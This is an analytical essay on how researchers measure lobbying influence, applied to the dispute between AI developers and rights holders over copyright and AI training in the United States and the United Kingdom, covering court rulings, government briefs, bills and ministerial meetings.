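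On average, business scored −1.82 and citizen groups scored 25.16. The Commission mostly proposes new regulation, which citizen groups tend to want, so they gain whenever a proposal passes. Their higher score therefore doesn't show that they have more power in Brussels, and on the typical issue business was closer than they were to the final law. The three researchers are careful to call their measure "success", and say they cannot rule out that some groups were merely lucky. They also start with published proposals, so their figures leave out any regulation that business persuaded the Commission to abandon earlier.

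Their results do suggest that business does better when outside groups agree. It averaged 9.57 on issues where those groups largely agreed and −8.65 where they were sharply divided. Few issues divide outside groups more sharply than AI training, but we can't predict how that dispute will end from a study of EU laws from before 2011.

An average also gives every request the same weight. Dür imagines a group that succeeds on only 20% of its issues, but those are the ones it cares about most. AI Progress made three specific requests to the White House, and a developer might be happy to lose the other two if it secured the affirmation of fair use.

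### Looking for borrowed wording

Text comparison requires dated copies of the draft rule, the final rule and the lobbies' submissions. The researcher sets aside everything already in the draft, then uses software to search the new passages for long runs of words that also appear in a submission. She has to check the matches by hand, because statutes and stock legal phrases produce many false ones. Long, unusual wording that matches a submission and entered the rule only after the submission arrived is good evidence that the drafters took it from the lobby or from a source they both used.

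The political scientist Maraam Dwidar has used text analysis to study many American rulemakings. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of the work, agencies change their rules in response to groups' comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Similar wording can also link a company's comments to those of charities it funds, a possible sign of hidden sponsorship.

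A match can still mislead. Several groups may have used the same text, as CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice did in their court briefs, so a match may not identify which group supplied it. Or an official who had already decided on a policy may copy a lobby's paragraph because it is well drafted. The method also misses a good deal of influence, because officials can paraphrase, and a deleted clause leaves no new wording to find. AI developers who oppose a duty to disclose training data would usually succeed by getting that clause deleted.

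### What studies of many decisions have found

Researchers can also estimate policy positions from the words in a text. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, analysed 56 European Commission proposals and the consultation submissions of 2,696 interest groups. A program called Wordfish, which needs no list of key terms, placed the texts for each proposal along a single line according to how often they used particular words. In a copyright consultation, submissions that often use "innovation" might end up towards one end and those that often use "remuneration" towards the other.

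Klüver counted a group as successful if the Commission's formal proposal, or later the final law, was closer to the group's position than the Commission's early draft had been. To check the positions estimated with Wordfish, Klüver asked groups to name their allies and opponents. Of the 347 groups that answered, about 80% had been placed correctly in relation to those allies and opponents.

Groups were more likely to succeed when their side supplied a larger share of the information. Each additional percentage point raised their odds of success by 2.2% while the Commission was drafting and by 1.8% afterwards. A ten-point increase during drafting would raise the odds by about 24%. The amount that a single group supplied made no detectable difference. In a companion article, Klüver reports that a side's economic power and support among citizens also matter. These results suggest that researchers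 should score sides as well as individual companies. But Klüver measured information by counting words, and a side with more members usually writes more, so the count may partly reflect how many groups agreed.

Voltolini (2013), in *Book review*, praises the scale of Klüver's 2013 book on the same subject, *Lobbying in the European Union*, but points out that it misses groups that lobby outside consultations and cannot show how anyone's influence worked. The 2012 article also leaves out the EU's REACH chemicals law, because more than 6,000 groups responded and analysing it would have taken more work than all the other cases together. It excludes submissions from individuals and any submission under 100 words. In the UK's copyright consultation, those rules would remove many of the people whose views were in dispute.

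Klüver found no significant difference in success between companies, trade groups and citizen groups, while Dür and colleagues found a large one. The studies measured success from different starting points, which may explain part of the disagreement. If an early draft already contains most of the regulation that citizen groups want, the final law can be only a small gain for them over that draft but a large gain over having no law.

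American agencies publish a rule before and after they take comments, so researchers can compare the two texts. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

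Business comments may carry more weight because of their content. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings on toxic substances, in which the regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments. An agency that has to answer the points people raise will spend much of its time answering those firms. The firms gain this influence by paying for expertise, which a well-funded rights holders' association could also do.

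Other American studies show how much depends on what a researcher counts as a change:

- *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer language succeeded more than half the time, and requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often.
- Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations that went to the White House budget office for review. Rules were more likely to change there when only business groups lobbied, but the same did not hold for public interest groups. Lobbyists may also have gathered around rules that the reviewers already doubted.
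- Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, found that attention from Congress limited interest groups' influence over 40 rules.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the largest study of money and outcomes, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked randomly chosen Washington lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, not just the famous fights, and they followed each for four years. Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. On the 64 issues they could compare, the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time.

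Money may still help. Most sides included both rich and poor groups, and a well-funded campaign tended to attract well-funded opponents, so only 19 of the 98 issues had a large gap in resources. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues where they had the advantage, while challengers won only five of the twelve where they had a similar one. These numbers are small, but the developers' lead in federal lobbying spending is still a poor guide to who will win on copyright.

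The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile these results with the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of top interest groups do affect which policies pass. The effects of each side's total spending may cancel out while a few established groups remain influential. If so, a researcher would learn more by examining how a few well-connected organisations fared than by adding up everyone's budget.

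The advantage of existing policy matters most for the copyright dispute. A government that leaves a licensing requirement in place has done what governments usually do, so the result is weak evidence that rights holders' lobbying worked. The survival of American law is even weaker evidence of lobbying's effect, since both sides say they are defending it. Existing laws may also be the result of earlier lobbying, and four years may be too short to see who ultimately wins. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, return to the 98 issues to ask whether the original winners are still winning.

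### Influence that the scores miss

The invented country shows how far a score can be from influence. Developers still want 90 and rights holders still want 10.

| What happened | Lobby | Draft, then final policy | Final policy without that lobby | Score | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lobby moved the government | Developers | 40, then 60 | 40 | +20 | +20 |
| The government already agreed | Developers | 40, then 60 | 60 | +20 | 0 |
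| The lobby prevented a worse rule | Rights holders | 40, then 60 | 80 | −20 | +20 |
| Opposing lobbies cancelled out | Developers | 40, then 40 | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| Opposing lobbies cancelled out | Rights holders | 40, then 40 | 60 | 0 | +20 |

The most common mistake is probably to credit lobbying for a decision that officials already favoured. Both lobbies oppose a compulsory licence, for example, but American officials may reject one for their own reasons. Similarly, a politician who follows the polls can appear to be following whichever lobby the public agrees with.

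When a lobby prevents a worse rule, its members may still think it failed. To show its influence, a researcher would need to find the rule that nearly passed, perhaps in an unpublished draft or an opponent's list of requests. If two lobbies cancel each other out, the final policy may not change at all. Evidence that officials changed their minds in both directions along the way would then be more useful than the outcome.

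Influence is even harder to show when an issue never reaches the agenda. Yackee argues in *Ex Parte* that American interest groups often have important influence before an agency proposes a rule, both by shaping the proposal and by blocking it. A sample of published proposals leaves out the blocked ones. Officials may even drop an idea because they expect opposition. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform. The best evidence is plans that a government announced and then quietly abandoned, but officials abandon plans for many reasons and never announce some of them.

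### What would count as strong evidence

Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence, because documents are missing, and preference attainment to overestimate it, because groups get credit for lucky outcomes. The evidence is therefore stronger when both methods identify the same lobby than when only one does. One procedure combines a group's own account, other participants' accounts and the researcher's analysis. It has no rule for resolving conflicts between them, so the researcher has to judge which is least reliable.

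The most useful document records what officials intended before the lobby approached them. Without it, nobody can tell whether the lobby changed their minds or they already agreed. The request also has to be specific. Almost any decision could be said to "support innovation", but readers can check whether a government has barred officials from forcing companies to disclose their datasets. Coincidence is less likely if nobody else made the same request and officials adopted it soon afterwards.

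An internal note in which officials give the lobby's argument as their reason for the change would be stronger evidence still, particularly if they wrote it before anyone asked about influence. So would an admission that goes against the speaker's interest. A minister who says that a company changed her mind is more credible than a trade association that claims the credit, because she gains little by saying so and the association is advertising to its members.

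The researcher then has to test the other explanations. A court may have ruled, a new government may have taken office, or a trading partner may have threatened tariffs. If ministers in a similar country made the same change when the lobby wasn't active there, the lobby's influence looks less likely. Meetings, donations and large budgets show that lobbyists had an opportunity to influence a decision, which is a reason to look for the documents, but they don't show that anyone changed it.

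Claims about rights holders' influence need the same proof. To show that the Copyright Alliance's letter-writing drive had influence, a researcher would have to find an official who changed position after reading the letters or learning how many there were. Until officials release the relevant notes, researchers can report only that influence by either side is unproven, which doesn't mean there was none.

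## Has lobbying shaped the rules in the United States?

American rules on AI training are the same as before the lobbying began. Congress has passed no law on the subject, and judges still weigh the four fair use factors case by case. But the federal government's stated view of how those factors apply has changed. In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. In September 2026 the Justice Department told a court that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use, a position developers had been asking officials to take.

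### How the government's position changed

The Copyright Office opened its inquiry in 2023. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Office that intermediate copying, which makes copies that users never see, "has always been fair use", according to the group's *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO*. The group also opposed any law that would extend copyright to artistic style.

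After nearly two years of inquiry, developers had not persuaded the Office, which declined to adopt a general rule on whether training is fair use. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the Office wrote that the answer depends on "what works were used, from what source, for what purpose", and on how the developer controls the model's outputs. At one end of the range, according to another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, the Office thought fair use could protect noncommercial research that does not let anyone reproduce the works. At the other end, it thought fair use was unlikely to protect a developer that copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing material, especially if licences were reasonably available.

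The Office released the report on 9 May 2025 in a "pre-publication" version. The next day the White House dismissed the head of the Office, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, in an email that gave no reason. Critics connected the two events. The report was unwelcome to developers and her removal would have suited them, but that is not evidence that they asked for it. The administration had also dismissed Perlmutter's superior, the Librarian of Congress, on 8 May, before the report came out, so it may have wanted control of the whole Library. Perlmutter sued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend an appeals court order that lets her stay in office while the case continues, so she may still publish a final version of the report.

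AI Progress, the developers' copyright coalition, had made its three requests in response to the White House's call for views on its AI Action Plan. The plan, published in July 2025, granted none of them. It barely mentioned copyright, according to Complete Music Update's *After Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, big tech takes aim at statutory damages* (2025). At the launch, however, President Trump said that nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for every article or book, and that licensing every work "isn't doable". Developers had been making the same argument for months. The president had now made it publicly, but his officials had not yet put it in a policy.

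That September the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), which advises the president, asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Chamber of Progress used its reply to ask for help with the copyright lawsuits. It estimated that AI companies could owe up to $1.5 trillion, according to *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025). The group wanted an executive order telling the Justice and Commerce Departments to file briefs or intervene on the developers' side. The departments would support fair use, challenge the certification of large groups of plaintiffs and oppose "heavily compounded" damages, Bloomberg Law reported. If that didn't work, the group wanted the White House to draft a bill limiting damages, which Congress would take up in 2026.

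Damages matter so much because American law lets copyright owners claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving a loss. Publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the maximum rate, damages would come to $1.62 trillion. No court is likely to award anything close to this, but a company's lawyers can't ignore it. Class certification adds to the risk because it lets a few authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books the company copied.

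Chamber of Progress argued that Congress designed these damages half a century ago for individual acts of copying, and that fear of them makes developers settle before the courts can clarify fair use. The group has a point, since Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement ended a case that might have led to an appeals court ruling on training. But Anthropic settled over books it had downloaded from pirate sites, after the judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use. The writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks training should be legal but piracy should not, told Dayen that the group was trying to conflate the two.

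OpenAI also replied to the request for information. The letter from its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), sets out four priorities: manufacturing, energy, workers and national security. OpenAI may have been content to let a trade group address copyright damages, or it may have considered electricity more important that autumn.

In its *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress dated 20 March 2026, the White House said it believes that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law. It acknowledged that others disagree, supported letting the courts settle the matter, and said Congress should do nothing that would affect their decision. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law, and protecting people from unauthorised digital copies of their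 voices and likenesses.

### What the Justice Department told the court

Less than six months after warning Congress not to influence the courts' decision, the administration tried to influence it by filing a brief in the consolidated litigation against OpenAI in New York. The Justice Department filed the 19-page *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) on 1 September 2026. Lowenstein Sandler describes it as apparently the federal government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. A statement of interest works much like an amicus brief, which the judge is free to ignore, except that the department can file one without the judge's permission.

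The department's argument depends on treating training and output as separate uses. A developer copies an article to teach a model patterns in language, whereas a newspaper publishes it to inform or entertain readers. The department therefore called the training use "extraordinarily transformative", which favours fair use under the first factor. If a model later reproduces an article, the court can judge that output separately.

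Under the fourth factor, the department argued that the only relevant harm comes from outputs that substitute for a work by closely resembling it. It rejected the theory of market dilution, which holds that large numbers of AI-generated works can harm human authors even if no single output copies their work. As an example, the department cited Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argued that if general competition counted as harm, Didion would have owed Hemingway money every time she published.

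The Copyright Office's report had appeared to endorse dilution. The department called the Register's reasoning "threadbare" and told the judge that it deserved no deference. It also noted that she was challenging her removal.

The department also made policy arguments in the brief, warning that licensing costs would weaken American firms against foreign competitors that don't respect US copyright, leave the market to the few companies able to pay, and subsidise "old mainstream media companies". Richer (2026) reports in *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* that a spokesperson for the *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, replied that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against creators.

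The department's omissions are just as useful for judging influence. It did not address class certification or argue that statutory damages are excessive or unconstitutional. It came closest in a footnote, where it said that a few outputs that reproduce articles would not justify "massive liability" for other uses. It also discussed only copying at the training stage, so it did not defend downloading from pirate sites.

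### Requests and outcomes

The table compares the main requests with what the executive branch did. "Full" means the executive branch took the requested position or action, and "partial" means it did some of what was requested or only recommended it. The table also includes the Copyright Alliance's requests, because a score for the developers alone would be hard to interpret.

| Request | Made by | What the executive branch did | Match |
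|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm that training is fair use | AI Progress, 2025 | Took this position in the March framework and the September brief | Full |
| Reject a statutory licensing scheme | AI Progress, 2025 | Proposed only negotiated licences, and urged Congress not to decide when a licence is required | Full |
| Forbid governments to compel disclosure of datasets | AI Progress, 2025 | Made no such proposal in either document | None |
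| Give relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, March 2025 | Asked Congress to stop states regulating AI development | Partial |
| Order the Justice and Commerce Departments into the lawsuits | Chamber of Progress, October 2025 | Filed one brief, from the Justice Department, citing no such order | Partial |
| Challenge class certification | Chamber of Progress, October 2025 | Did not raise it in the brief | None |
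| Oppose compounded statutory damages | Chamber of Progress, October 2025 | Made only the footnote on liability for outputs | None |
| Draft a bill to limit damages | Chamber of Progress, October 2025 | Left it out of the framework | None |
| Let the courts decide fair use | Copyright Alliance, March 2025 | Agreed in March 2026, then urged a court to side with OpenAI | Partial |
| Leave licensing to voluntary deals | Copyright Alliance, March 2025 | Proposed only negotiated licences | Full |
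| Require public records of unlicensed training works | Copyright Alliance, March 2025 | Made no such proposal | None |

Developers made eight of these requests and got two in full and two in part. The Copyright Alliance made three and got one in full, one in part and one not at all. The proportions are similar, but the requests are not equally important. Developers probably wanted government support for fair use most, while the one request the Alliance got in full was something AI Progress also wanted.

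Some of the scores are debatable. One could count the footnote on liability as a partial match on damages. One could also give Chamber of Progress no credit for a filing that used so little of its request. As always with preference attainment, a match does not prove influence.

### Would the government have done this anyway?

Chamber of Progress's October request is the most plausible case of lobbying influence. The group asked for a specific action that the government had apparently never taken before, and ten months later the Justice Department took a version of it. The group also had good access to the administration. Dayen found that at least seven of its corporate partners had donated to Trump's White House ballroom project, which is evidence of access but not of influence.

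The request cannot explain the administration's view, however, because the president had already stated it in July 2025. Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) both quoted his remarks at length in their October submissions to his staff, as Complete Music Update noted. The October request might explain why the administration chose to act on that view in court. But the timing of the brief has another explanation, since the parties were about to ask the judge to rule on fair use without a trial, and a brief filed much later might have missed the decision.

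Earlier lobbying could still have shaped the president's remarks, since AI Progress, OpenAI and Google had all written to the White House before he spoke. But the administration was already hostile to rules that might slow AI. The Justice Department's brief quotes an executive order on sustaining America's "global AI dominance", which Trump issued on 23 January 2025, in the first week of his term. The White House did not ask for the AI Progress letter until the following month. Officials pursuing AI dominance would have been receptive to almost any argument for fewer restrictions, and in its September request for information the administration invited companies to name the restrictions they disliked.

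The national security argument is harder to separate from lobbying. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lacked fair use, the race for AI would be "effectively over", according to Columbia Journalism Review. The department's brief makes a similar argument about foreign adversaries. It also cites a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that failure to adopt AI could harm national security. Officials therefore had a reason to connect AI with national security that didn't come from OpenAI. But that warning, at least as the department quotes it, is about adopting AI, not about who pays for training data. OpenAI had already linked national security to copyright eighteen months before the brief.

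The legal reasoning has a long history independent of developers' lobbying. Since 2009, Sag has defended copying that doesn't pass on the original expression. He wrote that much of the department's argument follows this principle and that he broadly agreed with it, though he thought the department separated training from output too sharply. If a developer trained a model only on the Harry Potter novels and the model reliably produced close imitations of them, he argues, it would be artificial to ignore those outputs when judging why the developer copied the books.

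The department also relied on an article by Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, for its argument against market dilution. It quoted two California judges who called training transformative in June 2025. Lee (2025) summarised both rulings in Senate testimony that July, before Chamber of Progress made its request. A government lawyer could have written most of the brief from the case law and Lee's article.

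Support for fair use also comes from outside the industry. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, McSherry and Noble (2026) explain that the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed its own brief in the OpenAI case because a narrow ruling would affect researchers, artists, journalists and people with disabilities. The foundation has filed jointly with Chamber of Progress elsewhere, but it was defending fair use long before companies sold chatbots.

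The search for borrowed wording supports the same conclusion. The department cited OpenAI and Anthropic web pages as evidence that language models help scientists, and it cited an OpenAI court presentation on preventing models from reproducing articles. It did not cite the AI Progress or Chamber of Progress submissions. Nor did it address AI Progress's argument that royalties on billions of works would be unworkable, or take a position on whether licensing was feasible, an omission Sag regretted.

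The evidence suggests that lobbying may have affected whether and when the department filed, and perhaps the link between copyright and China. The evidence that lobbying created the administration's position on fair use is weak. Emails between the companies and the officials who approved the brief could change this assessment, as could a draft from before October 2025 showing that the department already planned to file.

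### What the courts have decided

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025, and both sides could quote from each ruling. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the use of books to train Claude "transformative—spectacularly so" and found it to be fair use. He considered Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from pirate sites separately and found that fair use did not excuse it. That part of the ruling led to the settlement.

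In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer. But he wrote that companies "will generally need to pay" for training material, because their models can flood the market with competing works. The authors who sued had barely argued this point, so his remarks were dicta, comments that did not decide the case and that other judges need not follow. The Justice Department devoted several pages to attacking Chhabria's reasoning, which suggests it took the remarks seriously.

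On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training. It held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had no fair use defence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train ROSS's search engine. Each memo paired a legal question with passages from judgments, and the contractor took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. A lower court found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes.

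ROSS's search engine showed users only passages from judgments, which nobody owns, and never Westlaw's headnotes. The appeals court still rejected ROSS's fair use defence, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The ruling counts against the Justice Department's argument that training does no relevant harm when it reveals none of the copied expression to the public.

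It is uncertain how far the ruling extends. The court stressed that ROSS's system was not generative, meaning it created no new text, and called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". A chatbot trained on novels is a less obvious substitute for any one novel than ROSS was for Westlaw. Copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in the generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision does not bind judges in New York, where the OpenAI litigation is taking place.

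That litigation began with suits by the Authors Guild and the *New York Times* in 2023 and now combines more than a dozen cases. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial. According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, news organisations urged him in October not to rule that training is fair use, arguing that the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles. He had not ruled by mid-November.

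Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The Copyright Alliance, record companies, publishers, actors, screenwriters and the economist Joseph Stiglitz supported the plaintiffs. Chamber of Progress, CCIA, Midjourney, library associations and the Authors Alliance supported OpenAI and Microsoft. Rijo reports that OpenAI has already quoted 20 supporting briefs, including the government's, in its own argument.

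The formal labels on these briefs are a poor guide to their arguments, so anyone counting briefs to measure support for each side would have to read them first. Hendrix lists Sag among those supporting neither party, but in the headings of *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag states that the purpose of OpenAI's use "strongly favors fair use" and that the plaintiffs' claims of harm are largely unsupported. Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and directors, also filed a brief that took no side, but its argument that licences for AI training are workable helps the plaintiffs.

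### Bills in Congress and the states

Neither side has won a federal statute. A November 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service concluded that copyright law applies to AI through existing doctrine, not AI-specific legislation, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026).

The TRAIN Act would give copyright owners access to developers' training records. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in 2025, and a bipartisan pair introduced it in the House in January 2026. The Recording Academy, the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support it. The bill would help owners gather the evidence they need to sue, but it would not decide whether training is fair use.

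Other proposals go further and, according to Giella, would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. They include two introduced bills, the COPIED Act and the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, and a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the TRAIN Act's sponsors, published the draft. It contradicts the Trump administration's position on fair use, so the dispute does not follow party lines.

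The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Congress passes only a small share of the bills its members introduce, so if these bills fail, that would be weak evidence of developers' influence.

Developers' allies suffered a clearer defeat in Congress. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws. Two months later House Republicans advanced a budget package that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, as Mintz reported. The Senate rejected the ban on state regulation by 99 votes to 1. The White House's March 2026 framework revived the idea in a narrower form, with exceptions for child protection, consumer fraud and some other areas, but not for copyright.

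That recommendation matters for training data because some of the pressure for disclosure comes from the states. California's AB 412, introduced in 2025, resembles the TRAIN Act and would require developers to answer copyright owners who ask whether their works were in a training set. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright counsel told California legislators not to impose such a duty. If Congress adopted the White House's recommendation that states not regulate AI development, California would probably lose the power to impose it, and developers would avoid the duty there without legislators having voted on disclosure itself.

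## Why did the UK government drop the exception it had preferred?

Developers who want to train models in the UK on unlicensed works need the government to change the law. Ministers have proposed such a change twice since 2022 and backed away both times. Developers often met the people in charge, and the government shared many of their hopes for economic growth. The British case is therefore a good test of whether a lobby with access to government gets the rule it wants.

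### The exception of 2022

In June 2022, the UK Government's press release *Artificial Intelligence and IP* promised a text and data mining (TDM) exception for anyone with lawful access to a work. The exception would cover mining for any purpose, and copyright owners could neither opt out nor charge for a mining licence, according to SCL's *UK government issues response to consultation about AI and IP* (2022).

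The government dropped the plan after seven months. The music industry opposed it, and on 17 January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged the Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright policy, to pause it immediately. On 1 February the science minister, George Freeman, told the Commons that the plan would not go ahead, according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*. In that day's debate he said that "these proposals were not correct", according to UK Music's *Cross-Party MPs Support Against Copyright Exception Leads To Key Ministerial Announcement* (2023).

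Ministers rarely call their own government's plan incorrect. The government withdrew the plan two weeks after the committee's report, which suggests that Parliament influenced the decision. But the country had also changed prime minister twice since the announcement, and the new government may have been less committed to the plan.

Freeman instead promised that the government would develop a code of practice with AI developers and rights holders by the summer, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2023). They never agreed on one, and two years later MPs still disagreed about why. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords] Debate* (2025), one speaker says that the previous government cancelled the talks and another says that the AI companies left them.

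### The opt-out proposal of 2024

Labour won the election of July 2024 and opened a new consultation that December. This time the government preferred a compromise, a copyright exception for any purpose, including commercial AI training, unless rights holders opted out in a machine-readable format. The exception would have come with measures to make developers more open about their training data.

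The government's proposal was less than many developers wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a broad exception with no opt-out. Anthropic told the UK government that this would give developers legal certainty and make AI safer and less biased. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, also supported a broad exception, arguing that the other options would help the "tech giants" at the expense of startups. Google supported a modified opt-out alongside a separate exception for research. Some members of techUK, the technology trade association, called the government's proposal the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive.

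Developers also wanted any opt-out to apply when they collected the data, through signals that crawlers can read. OpenAI warned that if owners could opt out at any time, it would have to check its data again before each training run, remove works whose owners had since opted out, and retrain. Several developers of large models opposed the proposal altogether because they expected too many owners to opt out.

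If access to ministers alone had decided the policy, the government would probably have preferred the broad exception. Lobbying may still have helped persuade ministers to prefer an exception with an opt-out over the existing law, though that would have been a smaller gain for AI developers than the broad exception.

### Who met whom

*Revealed*, an investigation by the British newsletter Democracy for Sale, counted 161 meetings in Labour's first six months between the government and five large technology companies or two industry lobby groups. Google had 46 of them. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met people from the sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, according to The Guardian. He met large AI companies 15 times from January to March 2025, and the consultation was open for eight weeks of that period. Google and Anthropic had four meetings each,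 according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025).

These figures cover all subjects. The newsletter Democracy for Sale also obtained documents about a July 2024 meeting at which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed to act as an industry "sense check" on the government's AI work. The meeting covered AI in public services, particularly health, and the newsletter does not mention copyright in its account.

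Lord Vallance, a science minister, gave Parliament figures for copyright alone. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces his estimate of how often officials from the technology and culture departments held meetings on AI and copyright:

| Month | Creative industries | AI companies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| November 2024 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
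| December 2024 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| January 2025 | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| February 2025 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 34 | 17 |

According to Vallance's figures, officials met the creative industries 20 times and AI companies nine times in the two months before the consultation opened. Critics complained that ministers had seemed to back an exception before consulting the creative industries, according to Complete Music Update's *Technology Secretary Liz Kendall ready to reset discussion on AI* (2025). The figures show that officials, at least, had met the creative industries, but not whether anyone took their advice. AI companies had more meetings than the creative industries only in December and January.

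Rights holders also had access to ministers. Culture ministers met trade bodies and industry leaders about the consultation, according to a second written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). News publishers, which own a lot of copyright, have long had excellent access. Hacked Off, a group that campaigns for press reform, counted 534 meetings between the press and the previous government in the year to September 2023, including 218 with Rupert Murdoch's interests, according to Inforrm's *Murdoch’s puppet show* (2024). Like the count of 161 technology meetings, these figures include meetings on any subject, not just copyright.

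None of these counts is complete. An adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, held 16 undisclosed meetings with American technology bosses, according to Hiru News' *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses*. Guardian reporters had to file four freedom-of-information requests over 12 months to get details. The counts also exclude think tanks such as the Tony Blair Institute, which the technology billionaire Larry Ellison helps to fund. One source called the institute's access to the prime minister's office "phenomenal", according to *Labour’s open door to big tech leaves critics crying foul*. The institute says its policy work is independent.

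Notes of what people said would be more useful than any count. DSIT's *Response* (2025), a reply from Kyle's department to a freedom-of-information request, lists briefings and notes for his 2024 meetings with Meta and Microsoft. The department withheld some of the information, partly to protect a "safe space" for officials and companies to discuss AI policy. Without such notes, outsiders can't tell whether a company asked Kyle for a copyright exception or he already wanted one.

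### The creators' campaign

Trade bodies such as UK Music and the News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers, ran much of the campaign against the opt-out. Organisations and individuals wrote template responses for others to send. Stars such as Elton John and Paul McCartney spoke out against the plan, and campaigners described scraping creative work as theft. On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, national and regional newspapers carried the same "Make It Fair" cover, and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of near-silent recordings. Owen Meredith, the News Media Association's chief executive, said publishers rely on copyright to invest in trusted journalism, according to City AM's *Tech secretary pledges to not pit AI against creatives amid copyright row*.

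The trade bodies and the stars campaigned under their own names, so this was open lobbying, not astroturfing. Newspapers could put their own cause on the front page, an advantage that developers could not easily match. Readers who saw the same message in rival papers may have taken it as a sign of wide agreement, but the papers' owners shared a financial interest in licensing.

### The fight in Parliament

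The government was also trying to pass the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords, tried to amend it to require AI companies to publish lists of the copyrighted works they train on. The requirement would not have settled whether developers needed a licence, but it would have helped copyright owners to demand one.

The Lords backed Kidron's amendment, but the Commons, where Labour had a large majority, removed it. In May 2025 the government used financial privilege to do so, a rule that lets the Commons reject a Lords amendment because it would cost public money. *Labour is making a catastrophic mistake by ignoring Elton John* (2025), a hostile newspaper column, called this subservience to big technology companies. In one debate a peer told ministers to stop listening to American technology companies. Baroness Jones, speaking for the government,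 replied that it was "as unfair as it is unfounded" to say ministers listened only to those companies.

The Lords gave way to the government in June. The Act that followed doesn't include the duty to disclose training data that rights holders wanted, but it required the government to publish an economic assessment of the four options from its consultation and a report on copyright and AI.

While the bill was still in Parliament, Kyle said the opt-out was no longer the government's preferred option. The formal decision came almost a year later, but Kyle's statement matters more for working out what caused the change.

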